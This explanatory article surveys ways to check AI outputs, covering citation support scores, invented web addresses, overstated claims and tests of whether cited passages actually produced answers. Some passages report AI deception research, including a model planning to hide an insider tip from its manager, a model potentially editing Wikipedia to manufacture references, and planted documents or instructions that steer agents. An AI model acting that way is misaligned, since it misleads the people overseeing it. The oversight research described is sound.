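# Checking AI outputs by tracing their sources or by inspecting them directly

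## What is the difference between tracing an output and inspecting it?

People use two broad approaches to decide whether to accept an AI output, such as a summary, a medical answer, a block of code or a photograph. *Source tracing* means establishing where the output, or the behavior behind it, came from. *Direct inspection* means examining the output itself for fabrication, errors or weak arguments, either alone or with the help of other AI systems. Both approaches developed in several fields at once, including natural language processing, media forensics and AI safety, which sometimes use the same word for different things.

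Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system for a report on a treatment for heart failure. The report contains the sentence "The treatment cut hospital admissions by 31%," with a citation to a published study. A table underneath lists 200 admissions in the year before the treatment began and 138 in the year after.

A tracer would look up the study, make sure it exists, and compare its figures with those in the table. If the system searched the web before writing, she might also ask for a log of the pages it fetched and see whether the study was among them. An inspector would check the arithmetic in the report itself (a fall of 62 from 200 is indeed 31%) and then the argument, which is weaker. A count before and after, with no comparison group, cannot show that the treatment caused the fall, because a mild winter could have caused it. The inspector might also give the report to a second AI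 system and ask it for the weakest point.

Historians have long made a similar distinction. In their manual *Introduction to the Study of History*, Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos called the study of a document's form and source external criticism. Next came internal criticism, which historians used to determine what the author meant, whether he believed it, and whether he had good grounds for believing it. Langlois and Seignobos also warned that if eighteen manuscripts have the same reading but seventeen are copies of the eighteenth, the reading has only one source. The same applies to twenty web pages that repeat the 31% from a single press release.

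### Where a tracer looks

The most familiar place to trace an output to is the document it cites. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this check precisely. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s." The statement must first make sense on its own, so "it cut them by 31%" must be rewritten to name the treatment and the admissions. The test allows some reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth in February 1943 and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. A sentence giving his age at the release as 25 passes the test, although the paragraph doesn't mention his age.

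A tracer can also look at the passages in the model's input. Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software fetches passages from the web or a document collection and places them in the input to help the model answer. The model may cite a passage that did not produce the sentence, because it can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a citation that fits, which researchers call post-rationalization. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) therefore distinguishes a correct citation, whose passage entails the claim, from a faithful one, whose passage also influenced it.

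Tracing can also go further back, to the examples on which developers trained the model. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular examples contributed to an output or behavior. It has to be an estimate because a trained model stores what it learned as numerical parameters, which by default contain no link to the original text (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, *Tracing the Data Trail*, 2026). The amount of text is also enormous. One public dataset, FineWeb, contains up to 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Major developers keep the origins of their training data secret, so an outsider may have nothing to search.

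Finally, a tracer can ask which system generated the output. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency, describes two main ways of recording this. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical signal that a generator puts into its output for a detector to recognize later. A *provenance record* is signed information, attached to a file, about how it was made and edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for these records. If the manager had received the report from a colleague, such a record could identify the product that wrote it and list later edits.

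### What an inspector looks for

*Artifact detection* means trying to recognize machine-made or altered content from traces in the content itself. In a video, these might be shadows that do not match the lighting, or implausible blinking. In text, detectors may measure how predictable the wording is. NIST notes that forensic specialists sometimes call this a passive method because it does not assume that anyone marked the content on purpose. Reading a watermark is an active method and belongs with tracing, although both methods help establish who or what made the file.

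In critique, a model called the *critic* looks for flaws in the substance of an output and reports them to a *judge*, the person or model that gives the verdict. For the hospital report, a useful critic would point out the missing comparison group. Critics don't always have to object. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and the judge saw the problem, the answer and the critic's response.

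In a *debate*, two AI systems argue opposing sides before the judge. One might defend the 31% as a fair estimate while the other argues that it misleads. The aim is for each to bring out information that the judge would not have found alone. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of a chatbot already has this structure. When the manager asks the system follow-up questions about its own figure, she is hearing from one advocate. In experiments where the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges have been less accurate under consultancy than under debate.

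### Support, truth, cause and maker

These methods answer different questions, and it is easy to take an answer to one as an answer to another.

| Question | What would answer it for the 31% sentence |
|---|---|
| Is the claim supported? | Finding that the claim follows from the cited study |
| Is it true? | Good evidence that the treatment itself reduced admissions by 31% |
| What caused it? | Identifying the passage or training text that led the model to write it |
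| Who or what made it? | Identifying the system that generated the report, and anyone who edited it |

Suppose the researchers did conclude that the treatment cut admissions by 31%. The sentence is then supported, but it may still be false, because admissions may have fallen just as far at hospitals that never used the treatment. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements are factual, and wrote that doing so would require pairing their test with a measure of source quality. The sentence could also be true but unsupported, if the figure is right and the citation leads to a study of a different drug.

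Knowing what caused the model to make a claim is even less useful for judging whether the claim is true. The model may have written 31% because a sales brochure in its training data contained the number. That might make the manager suspicious, but the brochure could be accurate. The cause also doesn't have to resemble the claim. Methods for tracing outputs to training data sometimes flag examples with unrelated content.

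A valid provenance record might show that a well-known product generated a report and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA says that such information alone cannot show whether content is true, accurate or factual. NIST adds that it can create a false sense of trust, for instance when someone takes an authentic item out of context.

### Two meanings of attribution

Much of the confusion between support and cause arises because people who study citations use *attribution* to mean support, while people who study training data use it to mean cause. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the two senses separate names in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. *Corroborative attribution* means identifying a source that supports a claim, whether or not the model used it, while *contributive attribution* means identifying a source that caused the model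 to produce the claim.

One formula covers both. Let Z be the set of pieces of the output that need a source, such as the 31% sentence, and let D be a collection of possible sources. A function v(z, s) scores how well a source s fits a piece z. The attributions are all the pairs whose score reaches a chosen cutoff α:

A = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

The two senses differ in what v measures. For corroboration, v is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise, where "supports" can mean a word-for-word match, a valid paraphrase or a logical consequence. This value does not depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

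For contribution, v compares the actual model with a hypothetical one trained on everything except s. Existing methods mostly compare the two models' *loss* on the output, roughly a measure of how improbable the text is under each model. Worledge and colleagues proposed comparing meanings as well. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source would change the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers," that source contributed, because the new answer no longer implies the original. If the answer would change to "3,475,000 meters," the source did not contribute by this measure, because the length is the same.

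A source can be both corroborative and contributive. A training document that matches an output exactly and also strongly influenced it is a sign that the model memorized the document. Worledge and colleagues restricted contributive attribution to training data, but Abbas and colleagues have since applied the terms to retrieved passages too. This extension is useful because changing a passage and asking the question again takes far less computation than training a second model.

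### Weak judges and deceptive systems

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions to show how the term's emphasis has changed. A 2016 definition concerned the effective use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022, the concern was systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will probably overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The hospital manager could have either problem, because she might not know enough statistics to judge one report, or she might receive forty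 reports a week.

The system may also be deceiving her. Definitions of deception vary. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, including a citation that a model invents only because training rewarded text that looked like one. *AI Deception* (2025) also requires the result to serve the system's objectives, but does not require anything like a human mental state. A narrower term is more useful for checking. A *deceptive system* here is a model that produces outputs meant to give its overseer a false belief, whether because someone told it to or trained it to, or of its own accord. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), there is good evidence that models will deceive when instructed to, and some evidence that they do so spontaneously. In one test, a model managing a fictional stock portfolio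 had received an insider tip, and when its manager asked for a report, its written reasoning sometimes included a plan to hide the tip.

An AI system can deceive without writing anything false. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication from omission and from pragmatic distortion, which means statements that are technically true but mislead through framing or emphasis. The hospital report could cite a study that does not exist, leave out the lack of a comparison group, or quote a real study out of context. Looking up the citation exposes the invented study but may not reveal the other two problems. All 50 benchmarks in Shi and colleagues' survey test fabrication, but only 18% test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. An honest mistake and a deliberate deception can also produce the same words, so the manager cannot tell which one it is from the 31% sentence alone.

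### What each approach relies on

Tracing depends on a record that the system cannot rewrite, such as the journal's own copy of the study or a retrieval log that separate software keeps outside the model's control. The reference list in the report does not qualify, because the system wrote it. Provenance records use cryptography to get the same protection. The software that makes a file computes a *hash*, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs it with a private key. If the file is later changed, it no longer matches the signed hash. This reveals tampering but does not prevent every attack. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove the record, and NIST warns of stolen keys and of malicious software that shows a user one document and signs another.

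The source also has to be trustworthy. If a complete chain of records leads back to a badly designed study, the manager may still be relying on an error.

Inspection works only when the reviewer can recognize a flaw once someone points it out. The manager might never have thought of the missing comparison group, for example, but she can see the problem as soon as a critic explains it. Suppose instead that the study reported 174 admissions after treatment, a fall of 13%, and that the system changed the number to 138 in its table. The report would be consistent, and an inspector who had only the report would have no reason to object. A tracer would find the mismatch by opening the study.

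Recognition also becomes harder as work involves fewer small, checkable steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that training methods that grade a model's reasoning one step at a time show encouraging results in mathematics when each step has a verifiable answer, but that open-ended work by AI agents often has no such answers to check against. A person can also make mistakes when carrying out a sound check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore bases its guarantees on separate error rates for how often a check passes a false claim and for how often the human carries out the check incorrectly.

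## Do the cited sources support what the AI says?

A reader can check a citation without access to the AI system. Researchers have automated the check because one AI report can contain more than a hundred citations. Most of their recent audits concern *deep research agents*, AI systems that run many web searches on a question and write a long report with citations.

### How a citation check works

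The checker first splits the text into claims. Software may cut it into sentences, or a language model may rewrite it as short statements that make sense on their own. "The treatment cut admissions by 31% and saved $2 million" contains two claims, and a source might support only one of them.

The checker then pairs each claim with its citation. This is easy when the citation directly follows the claim, but harder when a four-sentence paragraph ends with a single citation, because it may cover all four sentences or only the last.

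The next step is to fetch the source. This can fail because the address is dead, the page is behind a paywall, or the publisher blocks automated visitors, so a failed download does not prove that the page is missing. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether the page is relevant to the claim and whether it supports the claim. If the hospital report linked to a general article on heart failure, the article would pass the relevance test even if it gave no figures for admissions.

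Today's support tests are based on the "According to P, s" standard. Rashkin and colleagues had people apply it to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which scores support automatically. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines the two main scores. *Citation recall* is the percentage of sentences that follow from their cited passages, and *citation precision* is the percentage of citations that help support their sentences.

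Suppose the hospital report has ten factual sentences. Eight have one citation each, two have none, and six of the eight citations support their sentences. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. A system could raise precision by citing sources only for its safest claims, but this would lower recall.

The automatic scores are imperfect. Gao and colleagues found that they matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. When the software flagged a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66.1% of the time, because the software could not recognize partial support. Some later benchmarks are more lenient about partial support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a citation toward precision if it supports some key points of the statement, but gives a factual claim with no citation a recall score of zero.

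### Invented web addresses

The court in the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca* sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether models also make up web addresses. They requested each address that a model cited, and if the request failed, they searched for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a dead address as invented if the archive had no copy, since an archived copy would show that the page had once existed.

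When ten models answered the same research questions, 5–18% of the web addresses they cited failed, depending on the model, and 3–13% had no archived copy. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate of apparently invented addresses, at 13.3%. OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. None of the dead addresses from four OpenAI models with ordinary web search had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suspect that these addresses did not come from real search results, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

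They call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But the archive is incomplete, and a real page it never captured would count as invented, so the true rates could be higher or lower than reported.

Models can fix most dead links if they can test them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that classifies web addresses and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but repeatedly proposed addresses that the program had already flagged.

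### Working links without support

A working link shows only that a page exists. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models with web search write research reports. They then scored each citation on whether its link worked, whether the page was relevant to the claim, and whether the page's facts supported the claim.

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
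|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all eleven frontier models, links worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the cited sources supported the models' claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A manager who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would therefore notice little wrong. The three open-source models often failed to produce a report with citations.

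Support averaged 55% across the eleven frontier models. If each claim in a report independently had a 55% chance of support, all ten claims in a short report would be supported with probability

0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025,

or 0.25%, about one report in 400. Claims in a real report share sources and topics, so they are not independent, and the true figure is probably higher. Still, for a 90% chance that all ten are supported, each would need a chance of about 99%.

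Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of *tool calls*, the individual searches and page requests that a model may make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The proposed explanation is that reading more sources makes a model more likely to mix up which fact came from which source.

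The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, and the paper does not report how many citations each percentage is based on. GPT-5.4 also scored 36% at a limit of 70 calls in the second experiment but 47.7% in the main comparison, where frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. The table for the main comparison may be based on 30 questions per model rather than the 130 the paper describes, because every success rate in it is a multiple of one thirtieth and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions.

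### Why other benchmarks find more support

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results for an earlier generation of systems. Citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent, 81% for Google's, 90% for Perplexity's and 94% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search. Only two of the sixteen systems, both from Perplexity, fell below 50%. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this benchmark, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

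The systems were different. Du and colleagues tested commercial products, while Onweller and colleagues ran the models in their own research agent and required a minimum amount of searching. Several features of the scoring would also lower the later results.

Studies use different rules for pairing claims with citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to every preceding sentence that has no citation. If a paragraph has three sentences of background followed by a cited statistic, they check the citation against all four sentences, and it may not support the first three. Du and colleagues instead had a language model pick out the statements and their sources, and counted a fact only once if the report repeated it with the same link.

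Sentences with several citations are another problem. Suppose the hospital report says that admissions fell by 31% and costs by 12%, and cites one study for each figure. Onweller and colleagues would test the sentence against each study separately and give a score of zero to any fact that is absent or uncertain. The sentence could fail both tests even though the two studies together fully support it. ALCE's recall would count it as supported.

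The source text may also be incomplete. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters for the relevance test. They do not mention a cut for the support test, but if the judge saw the same shortened text, any fact further down the page would count as absent. Web pages change, and different download software can extract different text from the same page.

A single system can look good or bad depending on the measure. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues scored Nvidia's open-source research agent AI-Q at 87.6% for citation precision and 64.5% for citation recall on the same 50 questions. Someone who read only the precision score would think nearly all its claims were well sourced.

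The 39–77% range is therefore more useful for comparing models under one set of rules than for estimating how many AI claims lack support in general. The scoring rules stayed the same, so they cannot easily explain all of the fall with more tool calls. They could explain part of it if models with more sources write more sentences that combine sources.

### Claims stronger than their sources

A yes-or-no test of support also misses overstatement. Suppose that three of the manager's cited studies found fewer admissions, but only among patients over 75, and a fourth found no effect. The claim that "the treatment reduces admissions" would then be too strong, even with three sources behind it.

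Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). To measure it, they had a language model extract each report's main conclusions. A second model searched all the cited documents for evidence for each conclusion, and a third searched them for limits and contradictions. A judge then compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scored its smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. One report said that a machine-learning method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on mismatched data from different institutions. The cited evidence showed that the method reduced the problem, but that performance still got worse as the mismatch grew.

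A score of 3 or more means that a claim is materially misleading. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 did best, with 23–32% of their conclusions scoring 3 or more, depending on the set of questions. Gemini Deep Research did worst, with 85–93%. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator who rescored a sample gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. Two annotators gave the same score 58% of the time, which suggests that even people find it hard to grade the strength of a claim.

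One cause seems to be that the agents rarely open the pages they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were typically under 600 characters long. These would rarely include a limitation stated in the middle of a paper. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the agents the full text of the cited documents and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less.

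### Finding the step that introduced an error

Many research agents are made up of several agents. In AI-Q, one agent searches, another writes notes on the results, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. Any of the three could introduce an unsupported claim into the report.

Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors by starting with the final report and working backward, comparing each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, until they found an agent that had made a mistake. They distinguished four errors: a sentence might have no support in the agent's input, rely on uncited input, lose its citation, or keep only some of the citations it needed.

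For AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were traced to the orchestrator. Most of these were citation errors, and about 30% were unsupported content. This was surprising because 71% of the note-writing agents' sampled sentences contained a mistake, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. One reason is that many of the bad notes never reach the final report. The method is also biased toward the orchestrator because the search starts there and stops at the first mistake. If a note-writer made up a claim and the orchestrator dropped its citation, the method would attribute the error to the orchestrator.

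Only 3.8% of passages copied from a single page had errors, so Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator these passages instead of the notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, while the quality of the reports changed little. Results differ between systems, however. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the final errors were unsupported content, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that did not contain it.

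*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a more general method for tracing a claim through many processing steps. The method represents the process as a graph in which each piece of text is a node, whether a source document, an intermediate summary or the final answer. An arrow runs from each input to the text a model produced from it.

VeriTrail works backward from the final answer, one claim at a time:

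1. A language model reads the texts that fed directly into the answer and selects sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false. Software has already numbered the sentences and discards any number that does not exist, so the selection cannot include an invented sentence.
2. A language model judges from this evidence whether the claim is fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.
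3. If the claim is supported or the evidence is inconclusive, VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. If it is not supported, VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case it overlooked something.
4. The process ends when VeriTrail reaches the source documents, runs out of texts to examine, or reaches a set number of negative verdicts in a row.

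A companion article, Microsoft Research's *VeriTrail* (2025), gives two examples. One final answer said that US legislators had tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail traced this claim back through three layers of intermediate text about a North Carolina bill on insulin prices to a quotation in the source material. Another answer said that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The text one step earlier said only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales, and the step before that did not support the claim either. VeriTrail therefore located the error in the last step, when the AI wrote the final answer.

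Requiring more negative verdicts in a row before VeriTrail flags a claim makes its flags more accurate, but it then misses more unsupported claims. On summaries of 22 books, stopping at the first negative verdict caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims, but only 44.1% of the flagged claims were unsupported. Requiring three in a row caught 70.8%, and 75.6% of the flagged claims were unsupported. When it stopped at the first negative verdict, VeriTrail caught more unsupported claims than a method that fetched the 15 most similar passages from the book and judged the claim against them. VeriTrail needs a complete log of the intermediate texts, and one of the tested processes produced more than 100,000 of them. It also shows only how a claim may have come from the source, not what caused the model to make it.

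### What a perfect score leaves open

The manager's report could still mislead her even if each link works, each page is relevant and each claim matches its source. The citations might also make her less likely to notice. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) raised this concern in *WebGPT*, which describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and support its answers with quoted passages. They noted that citations made its answers look more authoritative, and that people already tend to rely too much on automated systems.

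Nakano and colleagues had added references because people can judge whether a source supports a claim far more easily than whether the claim is true. But training a model on those judgments also rewards it for choosing sources that seem convincing. The researchers warned that the model could cherry-pick references that did not fairly reflect the evidence, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. If five studies examined the heart failure treatment and only one found a benefit, a report that cited only that study would score perfectly on a citation check, because the check doesn't cover the other four. Singha Roy and colleagues' method has the same limit, because it searches only the documents that the report cites.

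Even an exact quotation may not support what the AI says. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that had to back its answers with quotations. Software confirmed that each quotation matched the source word for word, and people judged whether it supported the answer. A quotation can match exactly and still leave out a qualification in the source's next sentence. Hirsch and colleagues found that 4–6% of the passages that two research systems copied from web pages were missing context they needed. The GopherCite paper calls the method "just one tool towards trustworthy language agents."

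The source may also be poor. When someone asked WebGPT whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it found a page supporting the idea and answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought." Most support tests treat all pages alike, so poor sources are hard to spot from a score. A comment on the discussion site Reddit may be right, but under these tests a claim that repeats it scores as well as one based on a clinical trial. In Rao and colleagues' study, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations led to Reddit, compared with under 1% for the other models.

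Someone could also plant a source. For example, a seller of the heart failure treatment could publish a page with the figures it wants reports to repeat. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues which found that a single misleading document can lead a research agent to false conclusions in its final report. The AI system might also create the source itself. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow existing links, but argued for a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models access to the web.

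A source written by another AI system creates a similar problem, even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a model invents the 31% figure for a health website, and the hospital report cites that website. The link works and the page supports the claim, so the manager would discover the problem only by looking for the website's own source and finding none.

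## Did the cited passage produce the answer?

Suppose the hospital manager opens the cited study and finds the 31% figure in it. The citation is correct, but it may still be a post-rationalization. The AI system may have recalled the figure from its training data instead of taking it from the study.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model asked to name the capital of Germany. One passage in its input gives Berlin as the capital, and another describes Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the passage about the capital, citing that passage is faithful. But the model may have learned the answer in training and cite the passage because it matches, and the reader would see the same text either way. Some systems write the whole answer before they look for sources, so their citations cannot be faithful.

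This matters to an overseer even if every citation is correct. If the system chose the study to fit a finished answer, the two were bound to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the system reached 31%. The system might still give that figure after the researchers had corrected the study. The manager also can't infer much from a few correct citations about what will happen when the system's memory is wrong, because a system that reads its sources and one that only looks for sources that agree with its memory behave alike as long as memory and sources match.

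The finished text cannot reveal the difference, so researchers change the model's input and see how the output responds.

### Removing a passage

If a passage produced an answer, deleting it should make the answer less likely. *Leave-one-out* deletes one passage at a time and measures the drop in the log probability of the original answer:

drop(i) = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)

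Suppose the model gives "31%" a probability of 0.80 with all its passages, 0.05 without the cited study, and 0.79 without a general article on heart failure. The natural log of the probability drops by about 2.8 without the study and 0.01 without the article, so the study gets the credit.

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every passage or sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer runs because it deletes many sentences at once. It makes a few dozen copies of the input, each missing a random selection of sentences, and records how probable the original answer is under each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the answer's log-odds from which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. For an answer about the weather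 in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to identify the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes further ways to reduce computation, such as using a smaller model to narrow down which passages to test.

Removal tests can also expose instructions the model was not supposed to follow. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

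Citations do not always show which passages influenced an answer. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), an answer cited exactly the two articles that the benchmark lists as evidence. Removing one of them had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is a single case, and the output can change without its facts changing.

Removal tests become misleading when a fact appears more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and a sentence on both page 7 and page 34, so covering one chart leaves it visible in three other places.

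Yuan and colleagues took questions with such copies and covered either the location that the benchmark lists or every copy they had found. Across four models, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was covered, but not when all the known copies were. Testing only the listed location would have suggested that these answers did not depend on the document. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 53% of the answers stayed correct even with every known copy covered. The model may have learned those answers in training, inferred them from the rest of the document, or used a copy that the annotators missed.

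Yuan and colleagues therefore warn against rejecting a valid citation because the answer stayed the same when the cited passage was removed. If two passages contain the fact, no pattern of removals can show which one the model used. The model's memory is in effect another copy of the fact, and the tester cannot remove it.

### Changing a fact in the passages

A substitution test checks whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. The tester might change 31% to 24% in every passage and ask the question again. If the new answer is 24%, the model followed the passages, but if it is still 31%, the model probably used its memory.

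Abbas and colleagues ran this test on six models, mostly by changing dates. When they changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967 in the passages, one model answered that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. When they changed the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model gave the true date, 1037, and cited two passages that now contradicted it.

| Model (parameters) | Claims from memory | Answers that objected to the altered fact |
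|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 15.7% | 0.9% |

The share of claims that came from memory rose with model size within the Qwen family, although the differences among the three largest models are less certain. Size is not the only factor, because the Llama model had a higher share than a Qwen model nearly twice as large. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

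The largest Qwen model often flagged the altered fact. When asked about the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it repeated the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages. Leaving these answers out would raise the model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The rates also depend on how far the new fact is from the truth. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a date two centuries off is reasonable, so the smaller change is the fairer test. Small oversights in the experiment can also change the rates. An earlier version left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics."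 Correcting this cut the same model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The test can also err in the other direction, by crediting the passages with an answer that came from the model's memory. In the original question, memory and passages agreed, so either could have produced the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model could give the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. The test counts all 191 as coming from the passages, but it shows only that the model follows a passage that contradicts its memory, not that it needed the passage to answer the original question.

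Abbas and colleagues also tried to spot the claims from memory with an automatic support check. They measured how often the check ranked a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. The average was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with what it answers from memory, so those claims pass the check.

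That reasoning holds for ordinary use, even with a perfect checker, but it does not explain this result. The checker was run on the altered passages, which no longer contained the values the model had given from memory. A better checker should have flagged the mismatch between 1037 and 1866, so the experiment shows a weakness in the checking software.

A low support score doesn't prove that an answer came from memory either. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 for how well its cited passages supported its answers to scientific questions, and concludes that the model answered mostly from memory. But a model that misread its passages could get the same score.

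All six models in the substitution experiment are small, and studies of larger models have had mixed results. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models a one-sentence document with a false fact, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the false fact 98–99% of the time. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to about 85% for Claude and GPT-5.5. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, it fell to 6–12% for all three. So the same model can seem to rely on its sources or ignore them, depending on the prompt.

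In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize longer documents that contained either a claim the model accepts or its opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim as written about 99% of the time when it agreed and 67% when it did not. The gap was 7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 26 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. Many of the documents contained medical misinformation or social bias, which safety training teaches models to resist, and some of the failures were refusals. A substitution test on a strong model may therefore end in a refusal or a correction, neither of which shows where the original answer came from.

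### Moving the words to another passage

In a planting test of a citation, the tester copies a few words from the model's answer into a passage the model did not cite for them, leaving the facts unchanged, then asks the question again. If the citation moves to that passage, the model probably chose its citation by matching words.

Wallat and colleagues introduced this test with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited these passages without the planted words.

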